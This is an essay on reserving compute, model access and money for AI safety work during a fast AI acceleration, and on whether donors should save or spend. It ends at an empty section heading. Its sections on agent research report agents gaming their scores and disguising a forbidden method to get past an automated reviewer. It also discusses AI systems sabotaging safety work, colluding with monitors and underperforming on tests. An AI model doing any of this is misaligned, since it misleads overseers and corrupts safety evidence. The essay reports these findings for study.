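# Reserving compute, model access and money for safety work during a rapid AI acceleration

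## Why safety work might need resources at short notice

A reserve for AI safety work is money, computing capacity or a right to use AI models that somebody sets aside now to use at short notice later. Safety work means research and other work that reduces the risks of advanced AI, including defence against biological and cyber attacks. Few such reserves exist. The proposal to build them rests on a forecast that AI systems may come to do so much AI research that progress becomes several times faster. During such a rapid AI acceleration, much of the useful safety work would have to happen within months, and AI systems would do most of it, on chips that many other buyers want.

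### Compute, inference and AI labour

Compute is the processing capacity that AI systems run on, mostly specialised chips such as GPUs in large data centres. Developers use it first to train a model and then for inference, which means running the trained model to do work. Users can buy inference from an AI company through an API, which passes requests to the company's model, and the company charges for each request. They can also run a model on chips they rent or own, provided its developer has published the model's parameters or is willing to license them.

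AI labour is work that AI systems do in place of people. Its supply can grow far faster than the supply of researchers, because running another copy of a model requires only available chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the compute available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the work a given amount of compute yields at a fixed level of capability grows about tenfold a year. Together the two trends would multiply the number of AI workers by about 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. The paper also reports that the price of a fixed standard of performance fell about 500-fold in under three years, from $20 to roughly $0.04 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). This does not guarantee that the newest and best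 model will be affordable when demand for it is high.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Much AI research is work at a computer, so AI can do some of it. Better models find better algorithms, which lead to better or cheaper models, which do more research. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), only thousands of people now do research on the most capable models, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. In an intelligence explosion, the extreme form of this process, years of progress happen in months or less.

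The loop can keep accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance, many times in a row. If the first generation of automated researchers doubles the performance of its successor, but the second manages only a factor of 1.5, the burst of progress fades from the start. Estimates from several areas of software suggest that doubling research effort usually does at least double performance, and on that basis MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. Because such a loop improves the software on existing chips, capability could climb steeply while the world's stock of chips hardly changes, which is one reason to expect a scramble for chips.

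Ramez Naam, a futurist, disagrees in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises his argument: each gain in AI capability brings a smaller speed-up than the last, and further acceleration requires exponentially more compute and money. The same article cites work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. These objections concern how steep an acceleration could be. AI labour could still become useful for safety work gradually, in which case funders would have much less reason to keep resources in reserve.

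### Crunch time

The idea of a reserve owes much to Ajeya Cotra, who in 2024 led grantmaking for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. She set it out in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The interview was recorded on 20 October 2025, according to the host's summary, and released in 2026.

Cotra uses "crunch time" to mean the period when AI systems can do much of the research but are still under human control. Her usual example is about twelve months between the automation of AI research and a superintelligence that could easily take over the world, though she treats the length as uncertain and also mentions six months, eighteen months and longer. During this period, progress that people had expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years might arrive in a year or two. She considers twelve months too short to get everything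 in order and would prefer to stretch the transition over ten years or more.

In 2025, Cotra expected AI that beats the best human experts at any remote computer task to arrive in the early 2030s. A year later, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she wrote that a naive extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that the evidence behind this is partly secret and disputed.

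AI can already help with safety work, and Cotra agrees that nobody should wait for this window to start using it. She still gives two reasons to plan around the window. First, time would be short, which favours work that produces results quickly over work with long lead times. Second, the AI systems of that moment would by definition be good at AI research, so their users could direct them to build the skills that AI still lacks, for instance in biodefence or moral philosophy.

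### The argument for a reserve

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say publicly that they will rely increasingly on AI systems to make later AI systems safe, though at the time of the interview none had said what share of its AI labour would go to that purpose. If AI labour is the main input to safety work inside the companies, it will probably become the main input outside them as well. Cotra said that more than 80% of her funder's grant money went to salaries, and that in a few years most of it might have to go to API credits or rented GPU time. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said this could lead to a funder holding billions of dollars, ready to spend them very quickly on compute when crunch time comes.

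Funding decisions and chip purchases can both be slow. A grant at Open Philanthropy usually began with a fairly junior employee, who had to convince a manager, who had to convince someone higher up, through two to four layers. Cotra doubted that this process could produce a decision to spend a billion dollars on one strand of automated work, and she did not know what process could. Wiblin added that as a funder he would dither, for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm and having nothing left. A buyer of chips has to obtain them and find power and a building for them. Cotra pointed out that the buyer may then still need a deal to get the latest models onto them.

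MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technology of the last century arriving ten times faster while people think at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Similarly, if AI progresses at ten times its old pace, it will advance by what used to take five years while a grant committee spends six months approving a grant.

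Their paper also gives a rule for deciding which work to start early. Some tasks, such as the manual search for new drug candidates, can wait because AI will soon do them so much better that early effort will matter little. Others have to start early, since treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate and replacing a leader can take months or years. They count government procurement among the early tasks, because restrictions on buying software and worries about data privacy could keep officials from using advanced AI at a decisive moment. They think even a few months' head start in applying AI to a problem could be very valuable. A reserve fits this rule well because its holder leaves most of the research until AI can do it cheaply, but arranges in advance the money, contracts and permissions that AI cannot speed up.

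Finally, outsiders who wait may lose access to the best models. Cotra thinks a company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best model to itself, or might sell access at a price that reflects what it could earn by using the same chips to train its next model. She expected the opening phase of crunch time to be fairly commercial, with the leading companies within about a month of one another and eager for customers, but was very unsure about what would follow. The risk of exclusion therefore grows during crunch time, and on her account a funder who moves in the first weeks may need far less protection against it than one who moves in the sixth month.

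### Where the argument could fail

Cotra's plan needs a window between AI becoming useful and becoming uncontrollable that people can notice and that lasts at least six months or so. If the window lasted only days or weeks, nobody would have time to spend anything. The plan also needs AI systems with the right skills. They might excel at making the next model learn more efficiently but be of little use for anything else, in which case months of crunch time could pass with nothing worth buying. She considers this a serious worry for policy design, negotiation and philosophy, and a smaller one for technical safety research, which closely resembles work AI already does well.

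An AI system with aims of its own would have reason to do safety research badly. Wiblin suggested that this danger was specific to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Cotra disagreed, arguing that a system that might one day want to threaten people with a bioweapon has the same reason to undermine biodefence. Her answer is to check the work, but thorough checking takes time that the plan has little of, and checking lightly gives the systems power. Reserved money could pay for some of the checking, but it would not remove this difficulty.

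Some people would rather stop the acceleration than race to use it for safety work. Cotra also hopes for a slowdown and sees no conflict between slowing AI and using it for safety. She says a pause can be partial, with a growing share of AI labour moving from making AI more capable to protective work. Somebody would still have to decide what that labour does and pay for it. A pause would also give funders more time to arrange contracts, which weakens the case for having everything in place beforehand.

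The argument for a reserve could fail simply because the acceleration comes slowly or never. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that people often conflate: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating. Recent evidence made him much more confident in the first but only moderately more confident in the second, and the case for a reserve depends mainly on the second. If AI labour improves at a steady pace, funders can buy more of it each year through their normal grants, and holding back a large sum will have meant forgoing the safety work it could have funded in the meantime. Money keeps most of its uses while it is held, but chips age and contracts expire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a plan in this field must not assume more time than a very fast 2027 would allow, and must not collapse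 if the decisive events come later. Some preparations easily meet both conditions, such as a funder regularly testing how much of its grantees' work AI can do, or a ministry removing its procurement obstacles, because they are useful in either case.

### How money, compute and access combine

A simple relation shows why the parts of a reserve depend on one another:

safety work done = the smaller of (money ÷ price of compute) and (compute anyone will supply) × the productivity of the best model one may use

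The amount of safety work a holder can do equals the compute it can get multiplied by the productivity of that compute. The compute it can get is either what it can afford, which is its money divided by the price, or what suppliers will provide, whichever is smaller. Productivity is the safety work that one unit of compute yields, and it depends above all on which model the holder is allowed to run.

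Suppose, with invented figures, that a funder has $1 billion, an hour on one chip costs $2, and suppliers will provide 500 million chip-hours. With the best model, 10,000 chip-hours yield as much work as one researcher does in a year. The funder can afford exactly the 500 million chip-hours on offer and gets 50,000 researcher-years of work. Now suppose the money, the chip-hours on offer and the model's output per chip-hour each shrink to a hundredth: $10 million, 5 million chip-hours, and an older model that needs a million chip-hours for one researcher-year.

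| What the holder has in full | Chip-hours it can afford | Chip-hours on offer | Model | Researcher-years of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, chips and access | 500 million | 500 million | best | 50,000 |
| Money only | 500 million | 5 million | older | 5 |
| Chips only | 5 million | 500 million | older | 5 |
| Access only | 5 million | 5 million | best | 500 |
| Money and access | 500 million | 5 million | best | 500 |
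| Money and chips | 500 million | 500 million | older | 500 |
| None of them | 5 million | 5 million | older | 5 |

Having money or chips alone in full achieves no more than having none of the three resources in full. Full model access alone does better because it raises the value of every hour, but it still delivers only 1% of what all three deliver together. Adding a billion dollars to good access changes nothing while suppliers withhold chips.

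The hundredfold gap between the two models is deliberately large. If the older model were half as productive as the best one, a funder with money and chips but no access to the best model would still get 25,000 researcher-years, and would have little reason to pay much for access. The output also depends on the price of chip time. At $10 an hour, the same billion dollars buys 100 million chip-hours, which yield 10,000 researcher-years with the best model.

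API credits buy two of the parts together, the use of chips and a model, but only while the company keeps selling them. A holder that owns its chips has secured its computing hours and pays mainly for power and staff, but must find a model separately. The relation also leaves out time. Cotra gives the example of a theoretical problem that takes three or four insights, each building on the one before. A hundred AI systems working in parallel may find each insight sooner, but they still have to find them in order, so ten times the compute will bring much less than ten times the progress on such a problem. Productivity also depends on preparation, and MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend collecting specialised data and framing good questions early so that new models become useful sooner.

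### Who could hold a reserve

Philanthropic funders, governments and AI companies could each hold a reserve, but they start with different resources. A philanthropic funder has money and can spend it on work that no customer would buy, but it usually has no chips or model of its own. At the time of Cotra's interview, Open Philanthropy was already paying for ChatGPT subscriptions and API credits for many of its grantees. This is a small start on funding AI labour, but it doesn't guarantee access in a shortage.

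Governments have money and legal powers, and some could provide public compute, but they have trouble using AI themselves. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, civil servants in sensitive posts in the United States and Britain could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models in 2025. Cotra feared that regulators would end up with far worse tools than the industry they regulate. A government could therefore pay for an enormous amount of compute and still have few officials able to use it.

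AI companies already have the compute, model access and money in-house, so they could begin safety work within a day. For them, a reserve would mean keeping a share of their own chips and AI labour for safety work when competition is strongest and when they could also use every chip to train a stronger model or serve a paying customer.

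## What the reserve would buy: safety work done by AI systems

A funder that spends its reserve during crunch time will mostly pay for agents, which are AI models that work through long tasks by themselves. An agent reads the literature, writes code, runs experiments on rented chips and decides what to try next. The funder pays for the model, the chips, and the people who set the tasks and judge the results. How much safety this buys depends on the field's absorptive capacity, which is how much it can spend in a given time before extra spending achieves little.

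### Grants that grow with results

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed grants to raise this capacity. Funders would seek out projects that could usefully spend $100 million or more on AI labour for safety. He thinks the whole field should aim to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year within two or three years. These sums are illustrative.

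The grant begins with a pilot. An organisation describes a pipeline, a repeatable procedure in which agents do most of the work, and receives perhaps $5 million for a year: $2 million for salaries and overheads and $3 million for compute. The funder and the organisation agree beforehand what evidence would justify spending more. Usually this would be a plot of some measure of safety against money spent. For a project that looks inside models, the measure could be the number of distinct and seriously misaligned concepts that the agents find and a human expert confirms.

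If the curve rises as hoped, the funder quickly makes a second grant of about $14 million, including $10 million to run the pipeline at a larger scale. The funder and the organisation then agree on another milestone, such as four more points on the curve with little or no fall in returns. If the organisation reaches it, the funder grants $108 million, with $100 million for scaling and $8 million for everything else, possibly only a few months after the second grant. The organisation must publish what it has learned. It might then help AI companies adopt the method, join one of them or become a business. If returns are still high enough, the funder could increase funding to $1 billion.

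Across the three grants, spending on compute grows 33-fold while spending on staff and overheads grows fourfold. Hobbhahn's scheme therefore depends on a moderately larger team being able to direct and check far more AI labour. The small early grants also show the holder of a reserve which projects could use a large sum at short notice.

### Automating a pipeline and automating research

In an earlier post, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn distinguished pipeline automation, where people design a procedure and AI carries it out with small adaptations, from research automation, where AI also takes over the search for new ideas. He thought models could already run many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical about research automation. He expected it to progress in stages, from well-defined projects lasting half an hour to loosely defined ones lasting months.

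One of his pipelines is for monitoring, in which one AI model reads another's actions and flags suspicious ones. Before a new model comes out, researchers prepare tests of whether it colludes with the models it is supposed to watch, deliberately underperforms in tests, or is badly misaligned. They run the tests on release day and, if the model passes, add it to the monitoring system, which immediately improves. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built another such pipeline, an agent that retrains models to reduce known safety failures with very little human help.

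Pipelines suit a reserve because people can build them before the money is needed. Hobbhahn also recommends writing up well-defined research proposals now for later agents to work on. He asks which safety method could turn $1 billion of compute into a predictable increase in safety. His candidates include monitoring, automated attempts to provoke bad behaviour in models, and producing realistic tests at large scale. He calls automated conceptual research on alignment the holy grail, but finds current models poor at it and expects many grants for it to fail early.

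### Agents with a score to improve

The most favourable evidence comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests). For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly retrained a small open-weight model, with each attempt taking about half an hour on one chip, and shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard.

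Each problem came with three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with automatic scoring. For every benchmark, the researchers measured how far the training had moved the model towards a perfect score:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that rises from 40 to 70 points out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent had to improve the model on all of them. The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

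The leading method improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated adversarial conversations. For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

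This comparison is biased in the agents' favor. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing or revising it, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and therefore partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They show that the agents needed little guidance, since agents given a researcher's idea did no better than those that chose their own.

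A further experiment came closer to what a reserve would pay for in crunch time. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on improving the alignment of a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and brought the model to 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version. An outside funder could not have bought this experiment because it required access to an unreleased model.

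Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had earlier asked nine AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. They scored results on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning older methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. A funder that counts only successes on small models could badly overestimate the value of the work it paid for.

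### Agents with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something much closer to ordinary research. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for chips. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

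They clearly rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty chip set-ups, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped the promising ideas after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly found serious faults in the drafts, both agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

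The Claude agents left more than half of their model budgets unspent, so more money would not have helped them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days and produced a paper with much the same faults. More money might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, because running out partly explains why its experiments were too small. The evidence is thin because the study covered only two questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the team were also publicly sceptical of runaway AI progress, as they disclose. Still, the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data, which more compute does not fix.

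### Why the same model succeeded and failed

Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in both main studies, so the difference lies mostly in the tasks. Chen and colleagues had already chosen the problems, found suitable benchmarks and set the rules. Their agents learned within an hour or so whether an idea had worked, so a bad idea wasted little time. The agents of Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and they had no score from which to learn that they had given up on a good idea too soon.

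The two studies also set different standards. Chen and colleagues measured agents against ideas that researchers had developed in at most eight hours, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper good enough for a top conference, on questions the authors had worked on for months. Chen's agents fall between what Hobbhahn calls pipeline automation and research automation, because they invented methods but worked within a procedure that people had designed. This is the kind of work a reserve could buy in 2026. How much of it can be done depends on people who can turn a safety worry into something measurable, so Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

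The boundary may shift quickly, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with stronger models. They could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. A reserve holder may likewise find that the best model on sale is unavailable for the work it wants done.

### How many agent-hours $100 million buys

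Chen and colleagues paid about $4 in API charges for an hour of one agent's work and $150 for an hour of a human researcher's. The $4 excludes the chips the agent runs its experiments on. Renting one chip continuously for each agent, at an assumed $3 an hour, would bring the total to $7. Wen and colleagues used an older Claude model and report about $22 an hour for model use and compute together. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol cost roughly $60 an hour before chips, though that set-up ran several agents at once.

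The table divides $100 million by each of these prices. It then spreads the hours over three months, during which an agent can work for 2,190 hours and a person for about 520.

| Cost per hour | What it covers | Hours for $100 million | Working at once for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Claude Opus 4.8, model use only | 25 million | 11,400 agents |
| $7 | The same, plus one chip at an assumed $3 | 14 million | 6,500 agents |
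| $22 | Older Claude model, with compute | 4.5 million | 2,100 agents |
| $60 | GPT-5.6 Sol, several agents at once, model use only | 1.7 million | 760 such set-ups |
| $150 | Human researcher | 0.67 million | 1,300 people |

These are hours of activity, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth far more or far less than an hour of a researcher's. The prices also assume that suppliers will sell this much without charging more, which is doubtful in a shortage. Chen's agents mostly retrained very small models. Experiments on models as large as the ones companies sell would need many more chips, so the agents could become a small part of the total cost.

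Even at $22 per agent-hour, $100 million would buy far more work than anyone has prepared problems for. A project in which five agents work for 48 hours uses 240 agent-hours and costs about $5,300, so the grant would pay for about 19,000 such projects. Chen and colleagues had ten problems, and they stopped a team early if its scores levelled off. Somebody would have to supply thousands of new problems with sound measurements, or most of the money would go to work on the same few problems, with shrinking gains.

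People would also have to check the results. Suppose a researcher spends eight hours checking each project, at $150 an hour. This adds $1,200 to the cost of each project, so the grant would cover about 15,400 projects. Checking them would keep nearly 240 researchers busy for three months. Their time would cost more than $18 million, well beyond the $8 million that Hobbhahn allows for everything except scaling.

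### Measures that stop tracking safety

Hobbhahn's plan releases money when a curve rises, which gives both the organisation and its agents a reason to make it rise. When people or machines try hard to improve any measure, it can improve while the thing it stands for does not, which is known as Goodhart's law. Chen and colleagues saw this when they let agents work on a single benchmark and the improvements did not generalise. In another test, which required more original methods, the winning method for sycophancy scored at least as well as before on the agents' target but worse in the Petri conversations.

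Agents also cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden method to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. In the study by Wen and colleagues, agents found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, which let them score well without solving the research problem.

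Hobbhahn accepts that his grants may run into this, but replies that learning that every measure fails is useful, and that the funder should then stop that programme. This works if the failure shows up at the $5 million or $14 million stage, but a measure could also hold up under light pressure and break under the pressure that $100 million buys. The funder should therefore keep some tests hidden from the agents, as Chen and colleagues did, and replace them at every stage. It should also ask whether success would justify spending $100 million, which is a noticeable share of all the money available for reducing AI risk. A long list of misaligned concepts inside a model is worth that much only if it helps someone prevent a disaster, and it may not, because even a well-behaved model may need an internal concept of terrible behaviour to recognise it.

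### Checking work that no benchmark can score

Much of alignment research has no good benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts can reasonably disagree. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are most worried about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is judging from a set of tests how a model would behave if it had real power, since nobody can safely check the answer by giving the model that power and watching.

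Combining pieces of evidence is also difficult, because they may not be independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of five tests. It would pass all five about once in 3,000 times if the tests fail independently, but 20% of the time if they share the same blind spot. Copies of one AI model are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand of their studies may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

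Bowkis and colleagues argue that such errors would be harder to find in AI research than in human research, even if no AI system were trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems also make kinds of mistakes that human reviewers don't expect, and they may eventually produce arguments that nobody can follow. Careless use of the reserve could therefore produce a large and convincing body of evidence that a dangerous model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues propose training agents on easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over, or breaking hard judgements into parts that people can check, but both approaches are unsolved research problems. Some of the money would be well spent on these problems first.

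### Work that stays slow

Cotra expects AI to be best at work that gives quick feedback, such as coding, where a program either runs or fails. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she suggested that if AI proves very good at mathematics, a funder should shift towards mathematical safety research. This would make the reserve more productive, but the choice of which risks to work on would then depend on what the available models do well.

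Some research is slow because each step depends on the one before, as in her example of a theory that needs several insights in order. Experiments can also depend on earlier results. Chen's agents made about 30 scored attempts each within two days because every attempt was short. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked for five days, 30 attempts in a row would take five months, or most of a short crunch time. Hobbhahn adds that researchers should learn to tell whether a model recognises that it is being tested before they rely on tests of its behaviour.

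Buildings, factories and institutions take even longer to change. Hobbhahn notes that a single improvement to hardware or physical security can take months or years, and that companies rarely change their habits overnight. A safety method that needs a large training run inside an AI company will also need internal support just when everyone there wants the same chips. Cotra suggests building some things early, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines. An AI system might design an excellent mask during crunch time but be little help in manufacturing billions of them. Three masks for each of 350 million Americans, at an assumed $3 each, would cost about $3 billion, and that money is most useful while factories still have time to deliver.

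### Do paid experiments miss the core problem?

Some people who take the risks of AI very seriously would give almost no charitable money to compute-heavy experiments, partly because AI companies already run many of them. More fundamentally, they expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability after which alignment methods that worked on weaker systems stop working. If they are right, thousands of successful experiments on today's models would provide little evidence about the system that emerges after the jump, and success on benchmarks might give false comfort.

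The usual reply is that AI may advance in steps small enough for each generation to help align the next. Sonnet 5's work on the early Opus 4.8 is a modest example, but the two models were very close in ability, so it isn't evidence about a large jump. A second reply is that much protective work doesn't require aligning a superintelligence. Finding and patching software flaws, improving biodefence and monitoring early AI systems would all be useful if they gave people more time. Cotra is fairly optimistic that people can get such work from early systems they don't fully trust.

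These replies justify buying many experiments, but they do not answer someone who is confident that a sudden jump is coming. That person would want conceptual work instead, which is what AI systems currently do worst. Paying for AI systems that are better at it is risky because, as Hobbhahn himself says, a model that reasons well about vague alignment questions would probably also be better at making AI more capable.

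### How much the field could absorb

A post on the blog The Counterfactual questions whether safety research can absorb billions, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It recommends spending billions on media campaigns and political organisation first, since film studios, advertisers and election campaigns already know how to use such sums. It also argues that technical advances remain optional for AI companies until a law requires them. Hobbhahn's last step has this weakness, because no company has to use a method published by an outside team, even an excellent one.

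If agents do most of the work, research could absorb more than the number of researchers suggests. That number is still a fair guide to how many results the field can check and how many good problems it can set, and a shortage of people to evaluate grants is a further limit. Other ideas for very large budgets partly avoid these limits by buying something other than research. Hiring 50 leading researchers at $100 million a year each and 200 less senior ones at $10 million would cost $7 billion a year, though many of them would not leave their companies for any salary. Funders could also pay AI companies for cheap precautions they would otherwise skip, such as better physical security at data centres.

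Evidence from 2026 suggests that a funder could spend several million dollars on agents working on well-measured failures and expect useful results. The funder would have no comparable evidence for spending $100 million. In open-ended research, agents with $3,000 for model use produced no good paper, whether they spent less than half of it or all of it.

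## How much to save for the acceleration and how much to spend before it

A funder that cannot yet spend $100 million well on AI labour can invest the money until it can, or spend it now on something else. Researchers and grantmakers publicly debated this choice in 2026, when a lot of new charitable money was on its way. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

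### The case for waiting

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued that philanthropists should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it, in the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (listed 30 July 2026). The episode is an informal conversation about unfinished research.

MacAskill and Davidson's first reason for saving is investment returns. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy should also expect AI investments to grow enormously, plausibly 10 to 100 times, and they think market prices do not yet reflect this. A donor with $1 billion today might therefore have $10 billion or more by the time AI can do most of the research.

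The second reason is that hiring is slow. A charity that suddenly receives ten times as much money has to find, train and manage new staff, which can take years. If AI systems could replace human researchers, a funder could buy more work without this delay. MacAskill and Davidson would use such systems for biodefence, information security, interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), and neglected subjects that need only thought, such as population ethics.

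They also expect that when intellectual work becomes abundant, things that consist mostly of such work will become cheap compared with everything else. They think large institutions will be slow to notice, so donors who adapt faster may find "crazy philanthropic bargains" for a while. They reject the idea that donors must spend everything before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In a later episode, Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed how donors might still use money after superintelligence exists.

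MacAskill and Davidson raise several objections to their own case. New donors could crowd out those who waited, heavy spending could attract grifters, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities. MacAskill also worries that learning to give away huge sums may take a long series of real-world attempts that AI labour can't shorten.

In August 2026, Manifund, a platform that helps donors fund charitable projects, published *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply to a draft of the argument. According to the reply, the draft estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%. For a donor with $10 billion to give, 5% is about $150 million a year and 30–50% is $0.9–1.5 billion a year. Manifund offers no calculation behind its range, and it has an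 interest in earlier giving because it distributes grants.

### A rule for comparing the two

Suppose a dollar spent today does a certain amount of good. If the donor invests it instead, it grows by some factor, and there is some chance that the donor can still use it when the acceleration comes. Each dollar may then do more or less good than a dollar does today. Waiting is better on average if

investment growth × chance the money is still usable × later effectiveness per dollar, relative to now > 1

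The table applies this rule to some invented figures.

| Investment growth | Chance the money is usable | Later effectiveness per dollar | Product | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Spend now |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Spend now |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | Spend now |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | Wait |

If savings grow tenfold and have a 50% chance of being spent, saving does more good in expectation than spending now as long as a dollar spent later does more than a fifth as much good as a dollar spent today. People who agree about investment returns can still disagree about whether to save, because they may have different views of how much good later spending will do.

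The rule applies to the next dollar, not to a whole budget. A sensible donor funds the best opportunities first, so each dollar spent this year does less good than the one before, and at some point saving the rest is better. MacAskill and Manifund both favor spending some money now and saving the rest. MacAskill, as Manifund quotes him, sees current opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

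The three factors also depend on one another, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose a fast future and a slow future are equally likely. In the fast one, the investment grows 19-fold, but the donor has only a 10% chance of being able to use it. In the slow one, it does not grow, but the chance is 90%. Average growth is 10-fold and the average chance is 0.5, so if later effectiveness is 0.5, the product of the averages is 2.5. But the actual product is 0.95 in the fast future and 0.45 in the slow one. The true average is therefore 0.7, which is less than 1, so the donor should spend now. This matters for MacAskill and Davidson's argument because the futures with the highest returns may also be those in which people lose control soonest.

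### How fast the money could grow

An investment would have to roughly double every year to grow tenfold between August 2026 and the end of 2029, and nearly quadruple every year to grow a hundredfold. Hundredfold growth is hard for companies that are already huge. In October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Pillai's *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* values the gift at $48 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth about $960 billion. A hundredfold rise would take that to $96 trillion, close to what the world produces in a year. Tenfold growth, to $9.6 trillion, is easier to imagine.

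In the comments on Manifund's post, one reader objected to treating such returns as known, arguing that if they were easy to predict, many more people would already have bought the shares and the opportunity would be gone. Manifund replied that a donor could have done very well in recent years without unusual skill, since obvious AI investments such as Nvidia had risen a great deal. Past gains are weak evidence about the next three years, but the reply shows that Manifund's case does not depend on low returns.

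Prices could also collapse. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely it is that leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported that Anthropic's Claude put the chance at 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. If an investment would otherwise grow tenfold, a 10% chance that it instead falls to a fifth of its original value lowers the average growth only to about ninefold, so a donor who looked only at the average could almost ignore the risk.

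The donor would still have lost most of the reserve in the collapse. Another person Austin Chen consulted suggested that this might matter less than it seems, because a crash would probably mean that AI had slowed down and safety money was less urgent. But he also said a government might shut down one AI company in favour of another. Capabilities could then keep advancing while a donor who held shares in the company that was shut down had little left to spend.

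### Whether the money would still be usable

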